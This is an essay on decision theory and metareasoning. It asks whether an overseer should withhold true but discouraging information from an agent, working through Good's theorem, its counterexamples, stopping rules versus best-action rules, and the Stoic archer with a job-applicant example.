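# Whether an agent should be given information that would make it stop trying

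## What is the problem, and what are its two levels?

Decision theory, the study of how an agent with limited knowledge should choose, usually treats information as worth having. An agent that learns more before acting can fit its action to the facts, and a standard theorem holds that a rational agent cannot expect to do worse by looking at free evidence first. Discouraging news seems to be an exception, because some true information makes an agent stop trying, and an agent that has stopped trying will usually not reach its goal. Anyone who has such information and wants the agent to succeed therefore seems to have a reason to withhold it. The problem arises between people, as when a doctor decides how much of a prognosis to volunteer, and within a single mind or machine, if one part determines what another part learns.

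Suppose a woman is applying for a job. She has good experience in sales and some training as an engineer, and she has begun a letter that emphasizes the sales. A friend who works at the firm then learns that the manager wants an engineer. The friend knows her well enough to predict that, if she hears this, she will drop the application and spend her evenings on something else. If she doesn't hear it, she will send the letter, which has a small chance of succeeding. The friend could keep her trying without lying, just by staying silent. But she needs the same discouraging fact to write a better letter, one that leads with the engineering, so the friend cannot help her improve the letter without also giving her the reason to quit.

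The story also works without the friend. Suppose the applicant has a message from the firm, suspects what is in it, and leaves it unopened until the letter is in the post. She has then decided for herself what she will know while she works.

Both versions contain the same two roles. The *controller* is the part of a system that chooses actions in the world using the information it has. In the story, this is the applicant at her desk. The *overseer* is the part of the system, or the other agent, that decides what the controller learns. Decisions about the world, such as which letter to write or whether to send one, belong to the *object level*. Decisions about how to make those decisions, including what the controller will know, belong to the *meta level*. An overseer that practises *full disclosure* passes on every relevant thing it knows as soon as it knows it. *Withholding* means keeping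 back true information without asserting anything false.

Engineers do not always use the words this way. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses "controller" for the upper part of the system, which writes free-form instructions for a worker below it. As defined above, the controller is always the part that acts.

The two levels need not be separate parts of the brain. The philosophers Fletcher and Carruthers (2012), in *Metacognition and reasoning*, argue that people reason about their own reasoning with a collection of self-management strategies learned from experience and from their culture. If they are right, a person's "overseer" is a set of habits, and leaving a message unopened would be one of them.

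### Monitoring and control

In psychology, Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990) carefully describes the two levels as part of a framework for how people keep track of their own memories and manage them. It calls them the object level and the meta level, terms taken from the mathematician Hilbert, who wrote of metamathematics, and the philosopher Carnap, who wrote of metalanguage. The framework has three principles. The first is that cognitive processes fall into at least two levels. The second is that the meta level contains a working model of the object level, because a system needs a model of a process to steer it toward a goal, as Conant and Ashby had demonstrated. The third is that information flows between the levels in both directions.

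Nelson and Narens compare these flows to the two ends of a telephone handset. *Monitoring* is like listening, in that information passes up to the meta level, which revises its model of the object level. *Control* is like speaking, in that information passes down and changes the object-level process or its state, so that the object level begins, continues or ends an action. Speaking alone tells the speaker nothing about the other end, so the scheme needs monitoring as a separate channel.

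The relation is also lopsided because only the meta level has a model of the other level. Nelson and Narens illustrate this with arrangements that don't qualify as a meta level and an object level. A spy-like mechanism has information about a system but no power over it, like a time traveller who may not affect history. Two heads of department who discuss their departments with each other have a symmetrical relation, so neither is "meta" to the other. The applicant's friend is more than a spy on this account, because what the applicant does depends on whether the friend speaks or stays silent.

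Nelson and Narens's main example is a student preparing for an exam. The student sets a target level of mastery, studies an item, judges how well they have learned it, and stops when that judgement reaches the target. The decision to stop therefore depends on the student's estimate of their progress, which can be badly wrong. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which Nelson and Leonesio told people to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. The participants later recalled 49% of the items. They had only one period of study per item, and Nelson and Narens leave open how much motivation affected the result, but the participants still stopped well short of their target.

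Trying to remember a fact is still closer to the job applicant's situation. Nelson and Narens suggest that a very quick feeling of knowing or not knowing, in effect a forecast of success, decides whether a person starts searching their memory at all. They also insist that people's readings of their own minds matter even when distorted, because people act on them anyway.

### Deciding how much to think

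Researchers in artificial intelligence use the same two terms for a related problem, which they call *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning. Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, lay it out with three levels. At the ground level an agent behaves in the world; at the object level it reasons about how to behave; at the meta level it monitors that reasoning and decides what reasoning to do, and how much. (The object level as defined earlier covers the lower two of these, since for present purposes the controller both reasons and acts.)

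The basic metareasoning decision is whether to go on thinking or to act. Cox and Raja illustrate it with an *anytime* planner, a program that always has a usable plan and improves it for as long as it runs. The meta level compares the expected improvement from another round of planning with what the agent would lose by waiting. If the improvement is larger, the planner plans again. Otherwise the agent carries out the plan it has. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* treats the wider problem of which computations to perform, because no agent can perform all the ones that bear on its choice. Oh and Gobet's *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the usual measure, the *value of computation*, which is the improvement in the decision that the agent expects from a piece of thinking, minus what it loses by doing that thinking.

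A recent example is *When to Plan* (2026), which concerns an agent with two ways of choosing its moves. A reactive policy, trained by imitation, is fast and does well in situations like those in its training. A planner does well everywhere but is slow. A meta-level policy uses the agent's internal state to choose between them repeatedly during the task.

This work and the job applicant's case both concern stopping, but in different senses. An anytime planner stops thinking and starts to act, while the applicant gives up the goal, or at least this attempt at it. Research on memory is closer to the applicant's case. Oh and Gobet describe a model by Callaway and colleagues in which a person searching memory gathers evidence about whether the search will succeed. The feeling of knowing keeps the search going while success remains likely and ends it early when success is unlikely. The discouraging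 signal is useful in that model, because a mind that suppressed it would spend effort on searches that mostly fail. Any case for withholding discouraging information has to account for the fact that giving up is sometimes the right response to bad news.

Some designs include the ability to give up in the definition of a controller. In *Life, uh, Finds a Way* (2024), a controller applies two tests to its history so far. One determines whether it has reached its target, and the other whether it should give up. It keeps producing actions until one of the tests comes out positive. The history of the controller in the present puzzle can also trigger the second test, and the overseer has some influence over what goes into that history.

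### Control by choosing what the controller knows

The puzzle differs from most of this work in the kind of control the overseer has. The overseer either changes the controller's beliefs or leaves them as they are, and the controller then decides for itself, without being ordered to continue or having its choice of action taken over. In Nelson and Narens's terms this is still control, since information passes down and alters the state of the object level. But the overseer can keep the controller trying only by arranging for the controller's own reasoning to recommend it. The overseer therefore has to predict what the controller would do with each piece of news, and its case for withholding news can be no stronger than that prediction.

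The asymmetry in Nelson and Narens's scheme matters here too. A controller with no model of the overseer will infer nothing from the overseer's silence, but a person very often has such a model. An applicant who knows that her friend hears all the gossip at the firm may wonder why the friend has gone quiet, and may reach the conclusion the friend hoped to prevent by saying nothing.

*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017) describes an architecture that looks much like the split. A controller proposes an action, and a manager decides whether to carry it out or send it to one of several "experts" for an opinion. By choosing what to find out, the manager affects what the controller knows, but it can't withhold an expert's opinion, which goes into a shared history that both can see on the next round. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun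 and Malik, 2026) makes a more general proposal for a component that coordinates the flow of information between learning from observation and learning from action. This component takes over the filtering of training data that engineers now do by hand, but its purpose is not to keep a discouraged learner working.

The closest formal analogue to this problem comes from economics. *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (2021) analyses a principal who knows the quality of a task and an agent who must do the task without knowing its quality. The longer the task remains unfinished, the more the agent suspects that its quality is low. Without information from the principal, he plans from the start to stop at a set time if he has not finished by then. The principal cannot force him to continue but can choose what to tell him and when.

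Under one policy in that model, if the quality is low, the principal tells the agent so at a random time. Until that happens, the silence is slightly encouraging. At the right rate of disclosure, it exactly offsets the discouragement of not having finished the task, so the agent stays equally hopeful. This works because the agent understands the policy and correctly takes the silence as a reason to continue.

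The essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* informally describes a similar split within one person. It suggests that people have two evaluators of plans, one short-sighted and driven by emotion, the other concerned with the long term and with what others will think. On this view, motivated reasoning is the short-sighted evaluator's attempt to trick the other. This deception serves the near term, whereas the job applicant's friend acts for the sake of the goal itself. So we can't infer which part of a mind benefits just from knowing that one hides something from the other. The split between controller and overseer draws on all these literatures rather than a single founding text.

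### The two-route example

A small example with invented numbers makes the conflict exact. The controller can make one attempt, by route A or route B, or it can stop. Success is worth 100 to the controller, an attempt subtracts 20 whether or not it succeeds, and stopping is worth 0. The world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. For the job applicant, the world is favourable if the manager wants a salesperson, route A is the letter about sales, and route B is the letter about engineering.

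| Chance of success | Favourable world | Unfavourable world | World unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Route B | 0% | 18% | 9% |

The last column is the average of the other two because the two worlds are equally likely. An attempt with chance of success *p* is worth 100*p* − 20 on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 20%. This 20% is the controller's *stopping threshold*, the chance of success below which it expects to lose by trying.

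Now suppose the overseer receives a true report that identifies the world. In the first case, the overseer never passes such reports on and the controller doesn't know they exist, so the controller still treats the two worlds as equally likely. Route A is worth 35 − 20 = 15, route B is worth 9 − 20 = −11, and stopping is worth 0. The controller therefore takes route A and succeeds 35% of the time.

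Suppose instead that the overseer always passes the report on. In the favourable world, the controller takes route A, as it would have done anyway, and succeeds 60% of the time. In the unfavourable world, it can see that route B is now better than route A, but route B is worth only 18 − 20 = −2, so the controller stops and never succeeds. Its overall success rate is 30%.

Out of a thousand such controllers, 500 would be in the favourable world, and 300 of those would succeed with or without the report. The report changes the outcome only for the other 500. Without it, they would all take route A and 50 would succeed, but if they had it, they would all stop, so none would succeed.

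An overseer that counts only successes will therefore withhold the report. Yet the 50 successes this saves come from controllers taking the wrong route for the world they are in. The report would show them a route with an 18% chance instead of 10%, but it would also show them that even 18% is slightly too low to justify an attempt, so they would stop. Is a controller worse off with the report, given that in the unfavourable world it also keeps the 20 that an attempt would have used up?

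## Can a rational agent be worse off for knowing more?

In the two-route example the controller is better off with the report, although it succeeds less often. Subtracting the cost of an attempt from the average value of success gives each option a net value in each world:

| Option | Favourable world | Unfavourable world | World unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 40 | −10 | 15 |
| Route B | −20 | −2 | −11 |
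| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best option | 40 | 0 | 15 |

Without the report, the controller takes route A and gets 15 on average. With it, the controller gets 40 in the favourable world and 0 in the unfavourable one, which averages 20. Across a thousand controllers, the report leads to 500 fewer attempts and 50 fewer successes. Those successes would have been worth 5,000 in total, but the attempts would have used up 10,000, so they were not worth making.

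This does not depend on the numbers chosen. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof of the general result, now known as Good's theorem. It applies to agents who maximise *expected utility*, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before she chooses, and she expects to do better if the observation could give her reason to choose differently. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, paraphrases this as advice to look before you leap if looking is free. "Free" means that looking takes no money or time and loses the agent no opportunity, so the theorem does not cover cases where processing the information takes effort.

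Good had several forerunners. L. J. Savage had already proved the result in 1954, as noted in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) discusses a neglected version of the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had sketched the argument in the 1920s in a two-page manuscript published long after his death. In it, he remarks that finding something out must bring a gain unless it is irrelevant (Ramsey 1990).

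### The proof

Suppose the agent must choose one act *j* from a fixed list and can first observe which of several results *k* has occurred. Let *P*(*k*) be the probability of a result and *U*(*j* | *k*) the expected utility of an act given that result. If she chooses without looking, she has to take the same act whatever the result would have been, so the best she can expect is

max over *j* of [ Σₖ *P*(*k*) *U*(*j* | *k*) ].

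If she looks first, she can take the best act for each result, and she expects

Σₖ *P*(*k*) [ max over *j* of *U*(*j* | *k*) ].

Whatever result she sees, the act she then chooses is at least as good, given that result, as the act she would have chosen without looking. Since this holds for every result, looking first is also at least as good on average. The average of the maxima is therefore at least the maximum of the averages. In the two-route example, these are 20 and 15. They are equal only if a single act is best whatever she observes.

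Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' after-tax income. If the government can set a different tax regime in each state, it can do at least as well as with a single national regime, because it could choose the same regime for every state.

Ramsey also drew a graph of the argument, and Skyrms uses a similar one in *The Value of Knowledge*. The graph shows how the gain depends on what the agent believed beforehand. If *q* is the controller's probability that the world is favourable, route A is worth 50*q* − 10. Route B is always worth less than nothing, so the controller tries route A if *q* is above 20% and stops if it is below. A report that identifies the world raises the controller's expected payoff to 40*q*. The gain is 5 when *q* is 50% and only 1 when *q* is 90%. It peaks at 8 when *q* is exactly 20%, where trying route A and stopping are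 worth the same. A controller close to giving up therefore has the most to gain from such a report, though an overseer might be especially tempted to protect it from bad news.

The observation doesn't have to settle the question either. Suppose the applicant's friend has only a rumour, which is right nine times in ten whichever kind of candidate the manager wants. After a good rumour, route A is worth 35. After a bad one, both routes have negative expected value and the applicant stops. Her average with the rumour is 17.5, still better than the 15 she would average without it. But of every 500 applicants who hear the bad rumour, 50 are in the favourable world and drop a letter that had a 60% chance of success. Good's theorem allows for this because it compares expectations before anyone has heard anything. Graves extends the result to agents whose observation leaves them unsure even of what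 they have observed.

### What follows for the overseer

Good's theorem concerns a single agent who observes evidence and then chooses, whereas here the overseer has the report and the controller chooses. The theorem carries over if the overseer and controller value outcomes alike and have the same beliefs after disclosure. The controller will then choose what the overseer would have chosen for it, so the overseer has no reason to hide the report. Having the same beliefs requires full disclosure. If the overseer knows two relevant facts and passes on only one, the controller may choose an act that the other fact counts against.

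An overseer that counts only successes still hides the report, because hiding it raises the chance of success from 30% to 35%. An overseer that cares somewhat about the controller's costs falls between these cases. Hiding the report changes behaviour only in the unfavourable world, where it produces an attempt with a 10% chance of a success worth 100. The overseer gains from this if it counts the cost of an attempt at less than 10, which is half the actual cost to the controller. The applicant's friend would love to see her get the job and doesn't have to spend evenings on the letter, so the friend could easily discount the applicant's effort this much without noticing.

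So there is a case for withholding in this example because the overseer's values differ from the controller's. An overseer with exactly the controller's values could have reason to withhold if one of the theorem's assumptions failed.

### When looking changes the situation

The proof assumes that the agent has the same acts available, with the same values, whether or not it looks. Skyrms illustrates the assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked whether he is sure it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would prefer the novel, but learning who the villain is would make her prefer the biography, so she sensibly declines to find out. A defender of the theorem can fairly reply that looking isn't free in these cases, since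 it uses up the match or the suspense, but this makes "free" a demanding condition. Bad news that made the applicant write a worse letter would not count as free.

Information can also make an agent worse off because other people can see that she has it. Suppose the applicant's message sends the firm a receipt when she opens it, and the manager distrusts candidates who tailor their letters. If being seen to have read the message cuts her chance by route A in the favourable world from 60% to 45%, her average with the message falls from 20 to 12.5, below the 15 she could expect by leaving it closed. Reading it is a mistake whenever the receipt lowers that chance below 50%. The contents of the message do her no harm here, since reading it without sending the receipt would bring her average back to 20. An overseer who shared her aims would therefore try to get the news to her without the firm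 knowing before considering withholding it.

A reliable predictor can produce the same effect without watching the agent. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent will choose between a black box and a white box and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If the predictor expected her to look, there is $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. Otherwise there is $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. Before deciding whether to look, she thinks each prediction equally likely, so she expects the white box to contain $1 on average and the black box 50 cents. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box. If she does, she will conclude that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box. Her choice of box doesn't depend on the weather. It changes because looking also tells her that she is someone who looks, and the proof does not allow for that extra information.

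### When the agent will misuse the news

The expression for the informed agent assumes that she will draw the right conclusion from what she sees and then take the best act. Drawing the right conclusion means *conditionalizing*, or setting her new probability for any claim equal to her old probability for it given what she has learned. As Skyrms points out, she must also be certain beforehand that she will do both. He imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who reads the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option. Neither has reason to want information. An agent with present bias, who gives immediate burdens more weight than her earlier self would, also violates the assumption that she will take the best act.

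Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information merely because she is unsure whether she will conditionalize on it. He adds that there are good reasons to be unsure.

This exception fits discouraging news well. Suppose the friend's rumour is right only seven times in ten. After a bad rumour the applicant should put the chance of a favourable world at 30%, which makes route A worth 5, so she should still send the letter about sales. After a good rumour route A is worth 25. The average is 15, so the rumour neither helps nor harms a rational applicant. But if she treats a bad rumour as proof, she stops when she hears one, and her average drops to 12.5. A friend who foresees this has a reason to keep quiet, even if she cares about the applicant's effort as much as her own. That reason disappears if the friend can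 get the applicant to treat the rumour as only 70% reliable.

Skyrms has a general test for such cases. An agent regards a coming change in her beliefs as learning if, supposing she will come to give a claim a certain probability, she now gives it that same probability. Ulysses fails the test because he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but doesn't regard that future conviction as evidence that they are. He therefore arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to act on it if he does. The overreacting applicant also fails if she knows that she overreacts. She expects a bad rumour to convince her that she has no chance, but she now thinks her chance after such a rumour would be 30%.

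Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, in which the agent processes her evidence perfectly. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. When the agent glances at it, she learns the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and since two of these are even, she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. If the hand is at any even position, she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is odd. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is odd, or for one that returns a dollar if it is even. Before looking, she will refuse both bets because each is worth 50 cents to her, but after looking she will always buy the losing one.

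She can't correct for this, because on Ahmed and Salow's description she doesn't know exactly which evidence she has received. If she knew that it was "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53. Good's proof assumes that exactly one of the possible observations will occur and that they never overlap, but here they do. Ahmed and Salow accept that it is disputed whether someone can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, and claim only that the theorem can't be obvious if it depends on the answer. The clock is a poor model for a report that plainly states what the manager wants, though it may be a better one for a vague impression that things are going badly.

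### Other rules for choosing

Some exceptions arise because the agent follows a rule other than the one in Savage's theory. *Evidential decision theory* ranks each act by the outcome the agent can expect given that she performs it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the prediction is 60% likely to be right whichever choice she makes. Agents who take only the opaque box then average $600,000, and those who take both average $401,000, so an evidential agent takes only the opaque box.

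Skyrms adds a free peek into the opaque box and warns the agent that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. Whatever she sees, she will take both boxes, since that adds $1,000. Peeking is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, and on these figures she would give up almost $199,000 to avoid peeking.

*Causal decision theory* instead evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for this theory, provided that looking is free and the agent learns only about the state of the world from the results. Schwarz disputes this argument and offers the case of the black and white boxes as a counterexample, since a causal agent would decline to look out of the window. They disagree partly about whether what the agent learns from the fact that she is looking counts as part of the observation. Their disagreement doesn't affect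 the plain report in the two-route example, because nobody predicts whether the controller will read it.

A more familiar departure from expected utility is dislike of risk. In Lara Buchak's theory, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank within the gamble as well as on its probability. This permits a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais described. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people would rather have $5 million if the number is from 2 to 11 than $1 million if it is from 1 to 11. But if both options also pay $1 million for every number from 12 up, the second option guarantees $1 million, and most people switch to it. An expected-utility maximiser can't switch, because the same prize has been added to both options.

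Suppose someone with these preferences can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two options pay the same. If it isn't, both versions of the problem become a choice between a sure $1 million and a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. She would then choose the same option in both versions, which in one of them goes against the preference she has now. In that version she would rather not know. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, which the gains from good evidence do not always offset.

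Even a cautious controller can want bad news. In the two-route example, a controller that gives bad outcomes extra weight also wants the report, provided it would still try route A without it. Cautious agents like this kind of exchange because it replaces attempts that fail nine times in ten with a certain outcome of zero.

An agent with *imprecise probabilities* can also be worse off for knowing more. Some philosophers hold that an agent with little to go on should have a whole range of probabilities for a claim instead of a single number. Suppose the applicant knows that the manager is equally likely to want a salesperson or an engineer. A colleague tells her which one the manager wants, but she has no idea whether he always tells the truth, always says the opposite or does something in between. Whichever he says, her probability that the manager wants a salesperson spreads from exactly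 50% to anything from 0% to 100%, and the expected value of route A now ranges from −10 to 40. An agent who judges options by the worst value in the range will stop, so listening to the colleague reduces her expected payoff from 15 to 0.

This widening of uncertainty is called *dilation*. Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance Is Bliss* argues that people whose uncertainty takes this form are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict. An agent with a single probability would not have this problem here. If she gave the colleague even odds of being right, she would treat his remark as uninformative and send the letter.

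### Whether to blame the rule

Many decision theorists conclude from these cases that a rule is at fault if following it leads someone to pay for ignorance. Ahmed and Salow describe the usual argument, in which a bookie offers the Allais chooser a deal. The bookie is in effect an overseer who charges for withholding information: for a dollar, he will let her choose without first telling her whether the number is above 11. She pays, and gets a gamble that seemed to be available for free.

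Her defenders reply that real bookies of this kind hardly exist, and that she could avoid them if they did. They also deny that she threw the dollar away, because she knew she would choose differently if she heard the news, so the gamble she wanted was never available for free. More radically, some hold that rationality governs each moment of a person's life separately, so a loss spread over two moments need not involve any irrational choice. Ahmed and Salow don't consider these answers decisive. But they also point out that critics can't simply appeal to the value of free evidence, because a little evidence can move an agent away from the truth, and the two sides disagree about whether the benefits always outweigh that risk.

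Buchak has suggested that avoiding evidence seems wrong because it is a fault in an inquirer, even when it is sensible for someone who has to act. Campbell-Moore and Salow's *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues against this compromise: if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even by the standards of inquiry. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a further reason to reject the view that such risk-avoidance is rational.

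For imprecise probabilities, Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) favours rules that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require her to. The worst-case rule requires the applicant to avoid her colleague. A looser rule, which allows any act that is best under at least one probability in her range, would let her listen to him and still send the letter.

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle, *Conditionality*, that holds in both the clock and Allais cases. According to this principle, a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. She need not learn the answer. For example, someone betting on a coin could program a computer to bet one way if it will rain tomorrow and the other way if it won't. The proof is shorter than Good's. An agent who can make her act depend on the answer can still choose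 to do the same thing whatever the answer is, so she gains options without losing any.

In the two-route example, the best such plan by the controller's own values is to take route A in the favourable world and stop in the unfavourable one. This plan is worth 20. A device that could read the report and carry out the plan would serve the controller as well as disclosure would. The overseer has no such device, so it can make the controller's act depend on the report only by letting the controller know what the report contains.

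## Does the controller aim at the outcome or at the best action toward it?

The report stops the controller in the two-route example because that controller makes an attempt only if the chance of success is high enough to justify it. Another controller might always make the attempt with the best chance, however small that chance is. Both would rank actions by their *conditional chance*, the chance of success if the controller takes a given action, written *P*(*S* | *a*) for success *S* and action *a*.

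A controller that *aims at the outcome* judges its situation by whether it will probably reach the goal. It follows a *stopping rule*, taking the action with the highest conditional chance if that chance is at least the stopping threshold, and otherwise stopping. A controller that *aims at the best action* follows a *best-action rule*, taking the action with the highest conditional chance however low that chance is.

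Bad news can lower the routes' chances of success and change how they rank. In the unfavourable world, the report does both. The highest chance falls from 35% to 18%, and route B replaces route A as the best option. A controller with the stopping rule gives up because 18% is below the 20% threshold, while one with the best-action rule switches to route B regardless of the fall.

| Rule and information | Favourable world | Unfavourable world | Overall chance of success | Average payoff |
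|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, no report | Route A, 60% | Route A, 10% | 35% | 15 |
| Stopping rule, with report | Route A, 60% | Stops, 0% | 30% | 20 |
| Best-action rule, with report | Route A, 60% | Route B, 18% | 39% | 19 |

Out of a thousand best-action controllers that get the report, 300 succeed in the favourable world and 90 in the unfavourable one. The total of 390 is 40 more than when the overseer withholds the report, and 90 more than when the overseer discloses it to controllers with the stopping rule.

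Good's theorem explains why the report helps. A best-action controller behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that values success at 1 and failure at 0, and gives no weight to its own effort. Its expected utility is then its chance of success, so a free report can't lower the chance of success it expects. An overseer that counts only successes has the same values, so it has no reason to hide anything from the controller.

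The best-action rule loses value by spending effort on poor chances. In the example the loss is small because the 18% chance is only just below the threshold. The 90 extra successes are worth 9,000 and the attempts use up 10,000, so each of the thousand controllers is worse off by 1 on average than it would be with the stopping rule. If the best chance in the unfavourable world were 1%, a best-action controller would still spend 20 on an attempt worth 1. Its average would drop to 10.5, while the stopping rule would still yield 20.

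The best-action rule also can't lead the applicant to leave this letter and apply for a job she is more likely to get. She needs the stopping threshold to decide whether the goal is worth her evenings. The threshold is the cost of an attempt divided by the value of success, so her decision depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If the job were worth 120 to her instead of 100, her threshold would be just under 17%. She would then send the letter about engineering even after hearing the bad news, and the two rules would give the same result.

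### The overseer's version of the choice

An overseer chooses between messages as a controller chooses between routes, and it can aim either to make success more likely or to lead the controller to the right action.

The second aim needs a standard for "right". The essay *Selection vs Control* describes two ways of measuring an agent that searches for good plans inside a model of the world. One is how well the agent achieves its goals in the real environment, and the other is how well it picks high-value options within its model. If only choices within the model are measured, withholding information does no harm, because a controller that has been told nothing and takes route A has chosen perfectly given its beliefs, even in the unfavourable world. So an overseer that cares about right action must define it as the best action given everything the overseer knows, since otherwise it could meet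 its standard by telling the controller nothing.

With a best-action controller, disclosure serves both aims. Given the report, the controller takes the better route in each world, which gives it its highest chance of success.

When the controller has a stopping rule, overseers with different aims treat the report differently. An overseer that wants success withholds it, and one that judges actions by the controller's own values discloses it. A third, in between, thinks the right action is the one with the best chance of success. In the unfavourable world, this overseer wants the controller to take route B but has no honest way to bring that about. If it stays silent, the controller takes route A, and if it discloses the report, the controller stops. Advising route B without giving a reason would also fail if the controller thought about it, because route B is better only in the unfavourable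 world. The controller would infer that it was in that world and stop. The applicant's friend is in this position if she wants the engineering letter sent.

### Trying to succeed and trying to have tried

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Trying to Try* that people do badly when they attempt to adopt the aim of a best-action controller, even if that aim lets the controller hear everything and still keep going. Someone who says "I'm going to flip that switch" ordinarily means that she will make a plan that is as likely as she can make it to leave the switch flipped, and carry it out. Someone who says "I'm going to *try* to flip that switch" may have replaced this goal with the much easier one of having a plan that might flip the switch.

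Yudkowsky argues that it is far easier to convince ourselves that we are maximising our chances of success than that we will succeed. A person who wants to have "maximised her probability of success" can count her first plan as the maximum and, if she needs proof, think of a worse one. She can also define her available resources as whatever she doesn't mind spending. By this standard, someone who buys a lottery ticket with the dollar left over from lunch has done his best to make a million dollars.

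This objection to the best-action rule is weaker than it seems. *Trying to Try* describes ordinary, wholehearted trying as making the plan with the highest probability of reaching the goal, which is what the rule prescribes. The problem starts when the agent's goal becomes judging that she has followed the rule. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to modify itself should be immune, because planning how to plan should lead it back to the same plan. His claim is about how people deceive themselves, and his examples are easy to recognise but don't show how common the fault is.

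The best-action rule can go wrong when the agent overlooks an option. Suppose the two-route example also has a route C, which the applicant hasn't thought of. A former colleague now works at the firm and would recommend her, giving her a 30% chance even in the unfavourable world, again at a cost of 20. If she ranks only the two letters on her desk, she will follow the rule by sending the one about engineering and feel that she has done her best. Yudkowsky recommends asking what needs to be done instead of what one can do, which would make her more likely to remember the colleague.

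However, the stopping rule does no better when the list of options is short. An applicant who hears the bad news, sees that neither letter reaches 20% and gives up also misses route C, which would be worth 10 to her. If half an hour of her time is worth 1 to her, she should spend it looking for other routes whenever she thinks she has more than a 10% chance of finding one this good. Both rules need a list that includes looking for more options. But under the best-action rule, a controller that ignores effort could then keep looking indefinitely.

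Commenters on the essay raised a version of this problem. One had tried to become a historian and then a mathematician, and had succeeded only at the second. He could have put everything into history and gone without sleep, but he thought this would have been foolish, and that superficial trying is exactly right for things that are hard and not very important. Another commenter replied to a reader who was content to understand only some of Yudkowsky's posts, and called this "trying the optimal amount" rather than trying one's best. This seems correct. The reader set a threshold and kept to it, and doesn't need to pretend to have made the greatest possible effort. Yudkowsky's warning applies to someone who wants the goal badly, makes a moderate effort and calls it a maximal one.

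Such a person can't use expected utility as an excuse either. If an agent who values each life equally must choose between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand, she will take the 1% chance because it saves ten lives on average, even though she will almost certainly save nobody. She could easily decide in advance that she will lose, do only what the gamble formally requires, and say afterwards that it was always unlikely to work. But having chosen reasonably doesn't make the loss any smaller for the people who drown. By the calculation that made the gamble worth taking, each further percentage point she can add to the chance is worth another ten lives on average, as much as the first.

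By the same calculation, an applicant is wrong to treat "I'll probably fail" as a sufficient reason to stop. A low chance justifies stopping only if the prize, given that chance, isn't worth what continuing would take. So an agent who aims at the outcome should avoid both quitting just because success is unlikely and continuing without really trying to make it more likely.

### The Stoic archer

The ancient Stoics seem to recommend what Yudkowsky warns against. They held that a good life consists entirely in acting well, so bad luck can't spoil it. In Cicero's *De Finibus* (Loeb translation, 1931), a speaker presenting their view describes a man aiming a spear or an arrow at a mark. The man's ultimate end is to do all he can to aim straight, while hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". The speaker later adds that virtuous actions are right from the moment they begin,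 whether or not they are successfully completed.

If an archer whose goal is to aim as well as possible learns that a crosswind will carry most arrows wide, he uses the news to correct his aim. He can still achieve his goal, because he can aim as well as possible in any wind. An ordinary archer who wants to hit the target might stop shooting when he hears the same news.

Scholars disagree about who came up with the archer comparison and what it was meant to show. Sellars, in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, follows an ancient report that credits it to the Stoic Antipater, and takes it to illustrate an art in which even an expert can miss. Klein (2014), in *Of Archery and Virtue*, thinks it more plausibly came from the Stoics' opponent Carneades. On his reading, Cicero's speaker is pointing out how unlike the Stoic is to an ordinary archer, who does care about hitting the target.

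Carneades's strong argument, in Klein's reconstruction, is that every skill aims at something outside itself. Medicine aims at health and navigation at getting the ship to port, so if living well is a skill, it must also aim at something beyond its own exercise. The Stoics must then either include health, wealth and the like in a good life, and give up the claim that acting well is sufficient, or admit that they have two final goals, acting well and getting results. Sellars gives an everyday version of the complaint. He says it seems disingenuous to try to do something and then say you don't care when it fails, and asks why you would try if you really didn't care.

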